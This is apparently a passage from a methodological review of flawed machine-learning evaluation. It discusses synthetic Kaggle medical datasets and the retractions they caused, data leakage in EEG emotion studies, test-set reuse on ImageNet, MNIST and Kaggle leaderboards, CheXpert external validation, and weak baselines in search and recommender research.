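| Over 60 | 200 | 2,300 |

A model that assigns the higher risk to everyone over 60 has an AUC of about 0.66, counting ties as half. Anyone with the file can reproduce that number, and a held-out test set will give roughly the same result because it follows the same rule. There is no leakage or overfitting, but the model has only recovered the percentages that the programmer chose. If the programmer had chosen 1% and 9%, the AUC would be higher without adding anything to medical knowledge.

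The preprint's comparison of methods has the same weakness. Its finding is probably right, since statisticians already advise against dividing measurements such as age into categories. But if someone generated the stroke table with a risk that rises smoothly with age, exact ages would do better than categories because of how the data were made. The preprint also estimates that lowering a high-risk patient's blood sugar would cut the probability of stroke from 43.18% to 31.55%. It presents these figures as illustrations of the method and warns against treating them as clinical recommendations.

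External validation on well-documented patients would be more informative if the outcome is the same. Shaabeth and Lafta (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Data Source Heterogeneity*, compared the Kaggle table with data from a US health survey and from the Framingham Heart Study. However, the Framingham file they used records the ten-year risk of coronary heart disease, and they renamed that column "stroke". They justify this by arguing that the two diseases share many risk factors. But a stroke model could do badly on the Framingham data simply because it was being tested against a different disease.

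Shaabeth and Lafta also found that age and high blood pressure were associated with the outcome in all three datasets. This agreement does not show that the Kaggle table is genuine, because anyone inventing a stroke dataset would probably include those well-known risk factors.

### Kaggle's reply and the retractions

A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site relies on users to describe the data they upload. The spokesperson called the use of synthetic data on Kaggle "entirely legitimate" and said these datasets were meant for benchmarking and development, not as primary evidence for medical research. Neither table broke the site's terms of service, so Kaggle left both online.

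Synthetic data are useful for teaching and for testing software, and a repository cannot control what its users publish. But users can limit synthetic data to those purposes only if they know which data are synthetic. Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician who helped develop the provenance guidelines, wants repositories to improve their documentation. Kaggle told Gibson that it was working on ways to highlight synthetic data. Barnett also blames the site's incentives, since it gives rankings and badges to people who upload popular datasets.

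Researchers who use a dataset of unknown origin can say so in their paper. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* acknowledges that its 1,000 public records may be real, partly synthetic or entirely synthetic, and uses them only to benchmark methods.

Publishers began to act after Gibson and Barnett posted a preprint of their study in February 2026. By May, *Scientific Reports* had retracted three papers based on the tables and was investigating three more. Its publisher, Springer Nature, had published 11 such papers in total and said it would decide case by case, after giving authors time to respond. Elsevier, with nine papers, promised to investigate, and MDPI, with 11, said it was already investigating. QUT counted seven retractions across all journals by 10 July, fewer than 6% of the 125 studies. Gibson and Barnett want every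 affected article to carry an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while an investigation continues.

By July 2026, Kaggle had removed a different dataset, a collection of face photographs that supposedly showed stroke patients. It included celebrities, among them Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, and people with Bell's palsy, another cause of facial drooping. Barnett had told Kaggle that the collection was scientifically worthless, but Kaggle left it online. Barnett then matched four of the photographs to an article in a Canadian dental journal, and Kaggle took the collection down after the journal complained about copyright. *Scientific Reports* had retracted a paper based on the photographs on 29 June. The stroke table, which contains no photographs, stayed online.

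Photographs of children caused a similar problem in autism research. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) describes a Kaggle collection of unverified images from autism-related websites, which more than 90 papers had used by December 2025. The article proposes a register of validated, ethically collected datasets, with journals requiring proof of a dataset's status before they publish. Journals could enforce this rule more easily than they could search every submission for fabricated values, but somebody would have to pay for the validation.

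### DEAP: known origin, faulty tests

Good provenance doesn't ensure that researchers test their models properly. DEAP is a well-documented dataset for recognising emotions from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Its creators recorded 32 healthy volunteers while each watched 40 music videos. After every video, the volunteers rated their emotions, including how pleasant these were, on a nine-point scale. A typical model uses one minute of EEG to predict whether the pleasantness rating was high or low.

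Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, examined 101 journal papers on DEAP from 2017 to 2023, favouring the most cited. They looked for four errors and found at least one in 88 papers (87%) and two or more in 46.

To measure the effects, Khan and colleagues repeated three of the errors on DEAP and on recordings from a watermelon. They fitted an EEG cap to the watermelon, recorded 40 one-minute trials and labelled them at random, so a valid test should give about 50% accuracy. The table shows their results. The DEAP figures are for predicting pleasantness.

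| Error | Papers with the error | DEAP, correct test | DEAP, with the error | Watermelon, with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of one trial in both training and test data | 58 | about 52% | nearly 100% | similar rise |
| Tuning settings with the test data | 33 | 62.5% | 84.4% | 77.6% |
| Choosing a model or inputs by test score | 31 | – | – | – |
| Selecting inputs using all the data | 27 | 62.2% | 77.4% | 17 points higher |

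The most common error is putting pieces of the same recording in both the training and test data. Researchers cut each one-minute recording into short pieces to get more training examples. With one-second pieces and a random five-part split, about 47 of the other 59 pieces from a test piece's trial are in the training data, on average. All 60 pieces share a label, so a program can label the test piece correctly by recognising the trial, without detecting any emotion.

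The gains in the table are not estimates of the error in each published score, because Khan and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour program. Such a program copies the labels of the most similar training examples, so it benefits greatly from neighbouring pieces. They also had to judge most papers from their descriptions alone. At least two people assessed each paper and the whole group discussed disagreements, but Khan and colleagues acknowledge that many decisions were judgement calls.

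They blame peer review because they found the errors by reading the published papers, so reviewers could have found them too. They did not examine the reviewers' reports and cannot say whether reviewers missed the errors or editors overruled reviewers who caught them. Reviewers had little to check, since only eight of the 101 papers provided working links to code or trained models, and most of those links lacked enough material to repeat the experiments.

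The papers' comparison tables also made weak evidence look convincing. Of 21 papers with comparable tasks and a table of earlier results, only four listed a score higher than their own. Thirteen omitted at least three already published models that had scored higher. Many of the omitted scores may have been inflated as well, but a reviewer who saw only the table would think the new method was the best so far. A correctly tested model with an accuracy of about 60% would have looked like a failure next to such scores.

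## ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CheXpert: old models on new test sets

In about a third of the emotion-recognition papers in the previous section, researchers tuned their models with the test data. Even researchers who never do this use published scores to choose which ideas to pursue, so over the years a whole field can fit its methods to one test set. In theory, this adaptive overfitting can make a benchmark worthless. But when researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and ran old models on them, the scores fell while the rankings hardly changed. Researchers have run similar tests in biomedicine to answer a somewhat different question.

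### How repeated scores can defeat a test set

Suppose someone fixes *k* models before seeing any scores and tests them all on the same *n* cases. The largest error among those scores grows very slowly with the number of models, roughly as √(log *k* / *n*). The danger is much greater if the person sees each score before designing the next model. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, explain that a simple strategy can then inflate a score by an amount that grows like

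$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

The strategy resembles the common practice of combining the models that score best. On a yes-or-no test, it needs no knowledge of the subject:

1. Answer every test case by tossing a coin, and submit the answers.
2. If the score is above 50%, keep the answers. If it is below 50%, reverse them all, which turns 48% into 52%.
3. Repeat with new coin tosses until there are *k* sets of answers.
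4. For each test case, submit the majority vote of the *k* sets.

With 1,000 test cases, each set of answers is right about 51.3% of the time after step 2, purely by luck. The vote combines these small advantages, scoring about 60% with 100 sets and about 69% with 400, so using four times as many sets roughly doubles the gain over 50%. On new cases, the vote would be right only half the time. The table shows the score this procedure would reach on test sets of different sizes.

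| Test cases | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 60% |
| 50,000 | 51% | 54% |

Simply picking the luckiest of 1,000 sets would give only about 55% on 1,000 cases.

Kaggle tries to protect its contests by dividing each test set in two. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the contest, but the private part decides the final ranking. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) calculated that the error of an ordinary public leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, and a deliberate attack quickly made its scores inaccurate. However, they found little overfitting in the real submissions to a contest on photo quality.

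Entrants do sometimes overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. Tries can also far outnumber test cases without such tuning. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in which programs solve puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

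### New photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, had been in heavy use for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they followed the original procedures as closely as they could. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the same larger collection as the originals, and 10,000 new ImageNet photographs from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the old ones. They then ran models from a decade of research on the old and new images. The table shows some of the results.

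| Model | Accuracy on old test set | Accuracy on new test set | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: AutoAugment network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
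| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, which wiped out about five years of progress. But the order of the models stayed almost the same, and a straight line predicted the new scores well from the old ones:

$$\text{new}=1.69\times\text{old}-72.7\quad\text{(CIFAR-10)}$$

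$$\text{new}=1.11\times\text{old}-20.2\quad\text{(ImageNet)}$$

Each point gained on the old test sets corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images.

These slopes are the main evidence against ordinary adaptive overfitting. Later models usually lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier models did. Later researchers had more old scores to learn from, so if their models' higher scores had come from fitting the old test images more closely, those models would have lost more accuracy on the new images, and the slopes would have been below 1.

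Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. To test this, they made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled Flickr photographs. The sets differed in how often paid workers had agreed that an image showed the labelled object. Compared with the old test set, average accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower on the set with the least agreement, 3.2 points lower on the middle one and 2.1 points higher on the one with the most. This small difference in how images were selected changed accuracy about as much as the progress in neural networks between AlexNet's successors and the best models of 2018.

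A harder test can also produce a slope above 1 on its own. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple formula for a model's accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Here *s* is the model's skill, *μ* and *σ* are the average and spread of the images' difficulty, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the new images were harder by enough to lower one model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the same change would lower a better model's accuracy from 95% to 89%. The better model's lead would grow from five points to eight, although neither model had overfitted.

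This slightly weakens the evidence from the slopes. If a harder test alone would have given CIFAR-10 a slope of 1.8, for example, a small amount of growing overfitting could have reduced it to 1.7 without anyone noticing. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that reuse could have raised every model's score by about the same amount, leaving the ranking unchanged. Detecting such a shift would require new test cases from exactly the same source as the old ones.

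### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, a 1994 benchmark of handwritten digits, offered almost that opportunity. Its creators prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out how the creators had processed the original scans, then reconstructed the missing 50,000 images. They also reconstructed the official 10,000 as a check, and models made nearly the same number of errors on those as on the originals. The table shows error rates for models trained on the official MNIST training set.

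| Model | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Simple neural network | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Three networks combined | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every model made slightly more errors on the recovered digits, as expected if test-set reuse had benefited them all about equally. The increase was small in percentage points, but VGG-11's error rate rose by more than two-fifths. The ranking was nearly unchanged. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, but their scores were too close to tell apart on either test set.

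The official digits are not a perfectly random sample of the 60,000. Half of them came from 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, whose writing was unusually clear. But those digits caused few errors, and the other half seems to be a random selection from the students who wrote the harder digits. A difference in handwriting could therefore explain some of the extra errors, but it is probably not the main cause.

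Yadav and Bottou also explain why models can keep their ranking even when their scores change. Suppose one model gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and another gets 170 wrong. After only 50 experiments on the same test set, a cautious confidence interval for the first model's error rate is 2% ± 0.5%, which includes the second model's 1.7%. But most of the digits don't help show which model is better, because both models get them right or both get them wrong. If only the first model gets 40 digits wrong and only the second gets 10 others wrong, the evidence for the second is strong enough to hold up after 4,545 such comparisons. This is the advantage of a paired test, which also helped in the drug-property comparisons.

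### What happened in 120 Kaggle contests

Kaggle's public and private scores allow a similar check on a much larger scale. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared them for 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Most contests split their test cases at random, so the private cases were no harder than the public ones. A large, consistent advantage on the public cases would therefore suggest overfitting.

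In 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was usually within two percentage points, and it favoured the private score about as often as the public one. Five contests had larger gaps, but four of them had small test sets or test data from very few people, and the fifth had not split its data properly at random. In a speech-recognition contest, entrants made 24,263 submissions against 3,171 public test cases. Such a ratio would leave plenty of room for a successful attack, although no single team made all the submissions. The best entries nevertheless scored about one point higher on the private cases than on the public ones.

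Roelofs and colleagues did find signs of mild overfitting. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, the best public scores were about one point too high. In several contests, statistically significant gaps were more common among the top entries than among teams' first submissions, but the test sets were so large that even tiny gaps could be significant.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reaches the less favourable conclusion that entrants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. But some of its plots show the contests with the largest average gaps, so they cannot show how common such overfitting is.

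### Why reuse does so little harm

Mania and colleagues found that the models' similarity is part of the explanation. They compared 66 ImageNet models and counted two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. Pairs agreed on 85% of images, compared with the roughly 62% expected if the models made mistakes independently. All 66 models correctly labelled 27.8% of the images, and all of them failed on 4.7%.

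As in the drug-property calculation, when models make the same mistakes, chance creates smaller differences between their scores. Mania and colleagues calculated that ImageNet's 50,000 images could give scores accurate to within one point for 257,397 models, if researchers had fixed the models in advance. Accounting for the models' similarity raised that number about fourfold. They found even more agreement, about 97.5%, among CIFAR-10 models from an automatic search that used earlier results to choose what to try next.

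People also behave differently from the coin-tossing attacker. They try plausible methods and tend to build on a new model only if it clearly beats the previous best, which is roughly the rule in Blum and Hardt's Ladder for contests. Recht and colleagues could not tell which explanation mattered more. Mania and colleagues leave open whether models for other kinds of data are as similar as those for images. In drug research, for instance, decision trees that use chemical fingerprints compete with networks that use SMILES text, and the two may make quite different mistakes.

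### Tuning every model on the test set

In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues deliberately tuned models on the test set, whereas the studies above look back at what researchers happened to do. They used five benchmarks, two of images or simple signals and three of text, with eight kinds of model for each. In each of 30 runs, they split the data again and trained every kind of model with 30 randomly chosen combinations of settings, for a total of 36,000 trained models. They then compared the settings that did best on the validation data with those that did best on the test data.

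| Benchmark | Examples available | Average gain from test-set tuning | Models that overtook a rival when only they were test-tuned | Models that did so when all were test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 0.1 points | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.6 points | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 1.3 points | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
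| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 1.1 points | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 2,767 | 1.8 points | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Test-set tuning raised the scores of all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs. When every model had this advantage, the best model on each of the five benchmarks stayed the same. Only two pairs of models swapped ranks, and the scores within each pair were too close to tell apart.

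Comparing a model tuned on the test set with one that wasn't was much less fair. On RTE, the language model BERT came fifth, scoring 67.9%, when tuned without the test set. Tuning on the test set raised its score to 69.6%, enough to pass two rivals that had been tuned without it. Koleiev and colleagues made the same unequal comparison when their test-tuned model climbed the drug-property leaderboards.

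Fregonara and colleagues also ran the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on the new images from Recht and colleagues. Settings tuned on the original test set scored about the same on the new images as settings chosen without it, so their small gain on the original test set had come from fitting its particular images.

The experiment does not test the square-root attack, because its random search ignores earlier scores when choosing new settings. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a search guided by those scores could overfit more. Each model also got exactly 30 tries, whereas in real research one laboratory may try thousands of settings and another only ten, so two test-tuned models may not have the same advantage. As the authors say, the finding is most useful when a field already tunes on its reported data, which is common in work on ImageNet.

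### CheXpert models on other X-rays

CheXpert, the chest X-ray collection from Stanford, also has a leaderboard. Entrants submit their program, and the organisers run it on hidden X-rays from 500 patients. This made it possible to run the same programs on other images without retraining them. Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *CheXpedition*, took the ten best available models from 94 entries and tested them on three kinds of new image:

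- photographs of the CheXpert test X-rays, taken with a smartphone from a computer screen
- 420 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a different institution
- 800 X-rays from collections made in China and the US to study tuberculosis, a disease the models had not learned to label

*CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) followed this up with eight models and a closer comparison with radiologists. It used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well yes-or-no answers match the truth. The MCC is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guesses.

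| Images | Ten models, average AUC (2020) | Eight models, average MCC (2021) | Radiologists, average MCC (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert test set | 0.924 | 0.570 | 0.568 |
| Photographs of those X-rays | 0.916 | 0.534 | – |
| NIH X-rays | 0.897 | 0.578 | 0.537 |
| Tuberculosis X-rays | 0.851 | – | – |

All eight models had a lower MCC on the photographs, and three did significantly worse than radiologists who had seen the original X-rays. The loss depended on the disease. Seven models did worse than the radiologists at finding fluid around the lungs, while on average the models remained about as good at finding an enlarged heart.

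On the NIH X-rays, none of the eight models did significantly worse than the radiologists, and five did better. For an enlarged heart, the models' MCC fell from 0.643 on CheXpert to 0.517 on the NIH images, but the radiologists' MCC also fell, from 0.566 to 0.492. The NIH cases were therefore probably harder to judge, so the models' lower score is not necessarily a failure to generalize. The comparison is not exact, because different radiologists read the two sets of images.

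These results are more encouraging than earlier work by Zech and colleagues, who found that X-ray models often failed at other hospitals. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that larger and better training data explain the difference, but they did not test this. Both CheXpert studies came from Stanford, which also produced the dataset, and both chose models from the leaderboard rather than typical ones. The NIH sample was also small, and its makers had selected it to include at least 50 cases of each disease.

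Rajpurkar and colleagues found that models with a higher average AUC on CheXpert's five diseases tended to have a higher AUC on tuberculosis. The CheXpert average explained 78% of the variation in tuberculosis AUC, which suggests that the leaderboard ranking carried over to some extent, but the estimate is rough because there were only ten models. The models also differed more than their leaderboard positions might suggest. All ten had an average AUC above 0.9 on the photographs, but their AUCs on tuberculosis ranged from 0.815 to 0.893.

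Neither study is a good test of adaptive overfitting. The photographs show the same patients as the CheXpert test set, so a model that had overfitted to those patients would keep much of its advantage. The leaderboard was also less than a year old when the 2020 study chose its models, and entrants could not see the test images. The studies are better evidence about external validation, because they show that some good models can work at another institution and that photographing the screen reduces accuracy somewhat.

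### How far the reassurance carries to biomedicine

The image studies give good reason to trust a ranking on a large, heavily used test set, unless the lead is tiny. Biomedical test sets are usually much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against adaptive overfitting. The original Tox21 test, CASF-2016 and the MIMIC-III mortality benchmark all have far fewer. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that even the Ladder can overfit severely when the test sample is small.

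A specialised medical benchmark attracts far fewer entries than ImageNet, which partly makes up for this. Some biomedical Kaggle contests also showed little sign of overfitting. A contest on detecting cancer in tissue images had 20,352 submissions and more than 57,000 test images, and one on predicting epileptic seizures had 17,782 submissions and only 1,574 public test cases. Roelofs and colleagues listed neither among their exceptions, but they lacked the individual predictions needed to calculate error bars for these contests, so they could have missed small amounts of overfitting.

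A test set is effectively smaller than it looks when its cases are related, as when many come from the same person. Three of the exceptions were contests with test data from few people. One, on decoding brain recordings, had about 4,000 test recordings from only seven people. The other two, on schizophrenia and on controlling a computer with brain signals, had test data from 58 and 10 people, respectively. Roelofs and colleagues attribute the gap between public and private scores in all three to the organisers dividing the data by person. They reasonably set these contests aside, because a different group of people can change a score without any overfitting. But a hospital will use a model on new people, so these contests are the ones most like medical practice.

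Paired comparisons are also weaker evidence when the test examples are related. In the MNIST example, 40 digits against 10 was strong evidence because each digit was a separate piece of evidence. If the 40 were brain-scan slices from three patients, they would be closer to three pieces of evidence than to 40. The same applies to a series of similar molecules that one model happens to predict well.

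Leakage is a separate problem, and a stable ranking does not rule it out, just as a stable score did not for the brain-tumour scans. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, most of them Kaggle staff, were surprised by how little overfitting the earlier studies found, and consider leakage the more important problem (*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, 2025). Their examples include skin photographs with a circle drawn around the worrying spot, and scans in which the model of the scanner was linked to the disease. They have an interest in promoting competitions, but the cases in this report also suggest that leakage often does more harm than reuse.

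The 2019 studies also tested models trained only on data chosen for the task or on similar collections. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tried contained detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets. Such a model may have learned the answers before anyone tunes it, so evidence about test-set reuse gives little assurance about its test scores.

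Differences between hospitals or laboratories can outweigh these effects. ImageNet models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on a new test set, even though Recht and colleagues built it using the same website, similar dates and the same instructions to workers. A second hospital may have different scanners, patients and diagnostic habits. If a model does worse there, we can't tell from the drop alone whether its developers had overfitted the first test set.

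With planning, dataset makers could separate overfitting from differences between sites. Recht and colleagues say the ideal would be to collect a larger test set, divide it at random and keep one half hidden for several years, but they found no such hidden half for either image benchmark. A medical test set would have to be divided by patient. The gap in a model's performance between the two halves would then measure overfitting, and the gap between the hidden half and data from another hospital would measure the difference between sites.

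## Shared datasets in search, recommendation, neuroscience and coding

Models that did better on ImageNet's original photographs also did better on new ones. But outperforming other methods means little if those methods are poor or badly tuned. Studies of search engines and recommender systems have found many such comparisons, even where the test data had no faults. In neuroscience, many findings depend on one small set of pictures. In coding, a leading benchmark lost its value partly because its tests rejected correct answers.

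### How a weak baseline looks like progress

A weak baseline is a comparison method that scores lower than it should, either because better methods already exist or because nobody tuned its settings. It can make a field seem to advance even on a large test set with no leakage or overfitting. Here is an invented example with scores from 0 to 1:

1. An old search method could score 0.31 with well-chosen settings. A research group runs it with its default settings, and it scores 0.25.
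2. The group tries 50 settings for its own new method on validation data. The best version scores 0.28 on the test set, and the group reports a statistically significant gain of 0.03.
3. A second group uses this new method as its baseline because it is the most recent. The second group's method scores 0.29.
4. A third group uses the second group's method as its baseline and reaches 0.30.

The three papers report gains that add up to 0.05. Each gain is real in the sense that the same programs would probably rank in the same order on new searches. But anyone who tuned the old method would do better than all three groups. A new test set, the usual remedy for adaptive overfitting, would not reveal this.

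Gains can also overlap. Suppose two techniques each find three relevant documents that a plain keyword search misses, but two of those documents are the same. A researcher who adds the second technique to the plain search would report three extra documents, but a search engine that already uses the first technique would gain only one. Researchers call gains "additive" if they persist when combined with other improvements.

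### Search: a decade of gains

Researchers who study search engines share test collections from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government programme. Each collection has documents, search topics and human judgements of which documents are relevant. TREC also keeps the scores of the teams that first used each collection, so later researchers can check whether their baseline is competitive.

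The usual score is average precision. For each relevant document, one calculates the share of documents ranked up to that point that are relevant, then averages these shares. If a topic has two relevant documents, ranked first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75. The score for a collection is the mean over its topics.

Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, compared results published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often with statistical significance, but there was little evidence that search had improved overall. A workshop paper by the same team, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, covers 108 papers and records the baseline and improved scores in each. In ad hoc search, where a program answers new queries on a fixed set of documents, neither score rose over the decade.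 Terrier, a free search engine, scored 0.248 on one collection, higher than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

Only three papers beat the best original TREC entry on any of the ad hoc collections. This is a demanding standard, because the best of many entries probably benefited from luck. But later researchers had the advantage of being able to study the relevance judgements before designing their methods. Scores did keep rising on one web-search task from 2003. Many results were hard to compare because the 108 papers used 83 different test collections, all variants of 11 originals.

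Other authors have cited this work as proof that ad hoc search stopped improving. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, consider this a misreading. The original graphs combined results from short queries with results from long descriptions of what the user wanted, and the best TREC entries usually used the long descriptions. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared only results from short queries, some published methods beat the best original scores, and on two collections most did.

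They also tested whether a gain over a weak baseline predicts a gain over a strong one. They took 71 entries from TREC's web-search contests and applied methods that reorder results to cover more of a query's possible meanings. The table shows how often four of the methods made a statistically significant difference.

| Reordering method | 19 weak baselines improved | 42 medium baselines improved | 10 strong baselines improved | 10 strong baselines made worse |
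|---|---|---|---|---|
| IASelect, given TREC's list of meanings | 95% | 69% | 30% | 0% |
| xQuADRel, with meanings from a web directory | 21% | 2% | 0% | 80% |
| Maximal marginal relevance | 0% | 2% | 0% | 40% |
| Facility location analysis | 42% | 17% | 0% | 20% |

The first method did best, but its list of meanings came from the relevance judgements, which a real search engine would not have. The strong baselines could still be improved, since a perfect reordering would have scored 24% higher on average than the methods did. The percentages in the last two columns are rough because there were only ten strong baselines. Even so, a researcher who tested facility location analysis only on weak baselines could report a success that would make some good search engines worse.

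### Neural search and a recantation

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, repeated the survey for one popular collection, Robust04. They found 109 papers with usable scores from 2005 onwards. In 36 papers, the baseline scored below 0.258, the median for TREC's own entrants on short queries. In 65 papers, even the best result was below that of untuned RM3, an older technique that adds words from the top results to the query. Only six papers reported a higher score than the best original entry, and the highest score dated from 2009. Some of the papers had other aims, such as faster search, so a low score was not always a failure.

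Yang and colleagues then added five neural networks to a tuned version of RM3. Only one, DRMM, improved the score significantly, from 0.303 to 0.315. The paper that introduced DRMM had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279, so the gain over a strong baseline was about half the original gain. The other four networks might have done better with more training data or different software.

Jimmy Lin, who worked on this study, had raised the same doubts in an earlier essay (Lin, 2018). He contrasted search research with language processing, where authors copied a table of earlier scores from paper to paper and added their own, which made it harder to leave out a strong competing method. But in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), Lin withdrew the criticism, mainly because of BERT, a Google language model that learns from large amounts of text before it is trained on a particular task. Models of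 this kind brought large, real gains in search. The earlier surveys were right about many of the published comparisons, but they did not predict well what neural networks would soon achieve.

### Recommendation: rerunning the neural methods

Recommender systems suggest films, products or places to users. Researchers usually test them by hiding some of each user's past choices and checking whether the system puts those choices near the top of its list. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to rerun 18 neural methods presented at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They succeeded with seven, using the original code and data.

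They compared these seven neural methods with simple methods, trying 35 combinations of settings for each simple method. One simple method suggests the most popular items to everyone. Others look for similar users or similar items. A random-walk method starts with the items a user chose, moves to other people who chose them, and then to what else those people chose. In six of the seven cases, at least one simple method often did better than the neural one. The table gives examples, including comparisons with SLIM, a linear model from 2011.

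| Neural method | Dataset and measure | Neural score | Simple method's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | Epinions, hit rate in top 10 | 0.495 | 0.664 (popular items) |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100K, precision in top 10 | 0.308 | 0.333 (similar items) |
| NeuMF | Pinterest, hit rate in top 10 | 0.872 | 0.874 (similar items) |
| NeuMF | MovieLens 1M, hit rate in top 10 | 0.712 | 0.716 (SLIM) |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens 1M, recall in top 20 | 0.184 | 0.291 (random walk) |
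| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall in top 50 | 0.414 | 0.400 (SLIM) |

NeuMF clearly beat the simplest methods on MovieLens and lost only to SLIM, by just 0.004. Mult-VAE was the only method that consistently beat all the simplest baselines, but it had no clear advantage over SLIM on another common measure.

Some of the original evaluations had faults besides weak baselines. The MCRec and NeuMF developers had used test scores to decide how long to train. SpectralCF had far outperformed every baseline on its developers' published data split, but that split did not resemble a random one. On new random splits, it did slightly worse than recommending popular items. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues corrected these faults before comparing the methods, so the table mainly shows the effect of stronger baselines. They ran most of the neural methods with the published settings, which is reasonable because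 the developers had chosen those settings for the same datasets.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), a larger study by the same team and a fourth researcher, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 reproducible neural methods.

### The same problem in newer recommenders

Later studies found similar problems. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, examined neural networks designed to infer what a user wants at the moment, such as a gift or new music. They could run the code for five of 13 papers, or 38%, almost the same share as in 2019. For each of the five, at least one tuned simple method performed better.

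Two of the five show how a weak baseline passes from one paper to the next. BIGCF (2024) used the same data as DCCF (2023). The table shows the share of hidden choices that each method placed in its top 20 when Shehzad and colleagues ran the code.

| Dataset | DCCF (2023) | BIGCF (2024) | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 0.189 | 0.206 | 0.245 |
| Amazon Book | 0.092 | 0.099 | 0.152 |
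| Tmall | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.116 |

BIGCF improved on DCCF on all three datasets, but both were far behind the best simple method. The BIGCF paper had compared its network with 15 baselines and the DCCF paper with 12, so using many baselines does not guarantee that a strong one is included. Most of the scores for baselines shared by the two papers were identical, which suggests that BIGCF's developers copied them.

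Both papers also gave every method the same embedding size, the number of values that a model uses to describe each user or item. Methods differ in the size they need, so a shared size can make some baselines perform below their best. It would be fairer to tune each method's settings separately, with equal effort for each.

A third network, KGIN, came with a faulty data split. For 17,290 of 23,566 users in its music dataset, some of the same choices appeared in both the training and test data. KGIN also took about 33 hours to train on a shopping dataset, compared with less than two and a half minutes for the similar-items method, which was more accurate.

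Shehzad and colleagues accept that complex recommenders can be useful. They point to another study in which some graph networks beat carefully tuned baselines, and to companies that use complex models successfully. Their results also do not cover the eight papers whose code they could not run.

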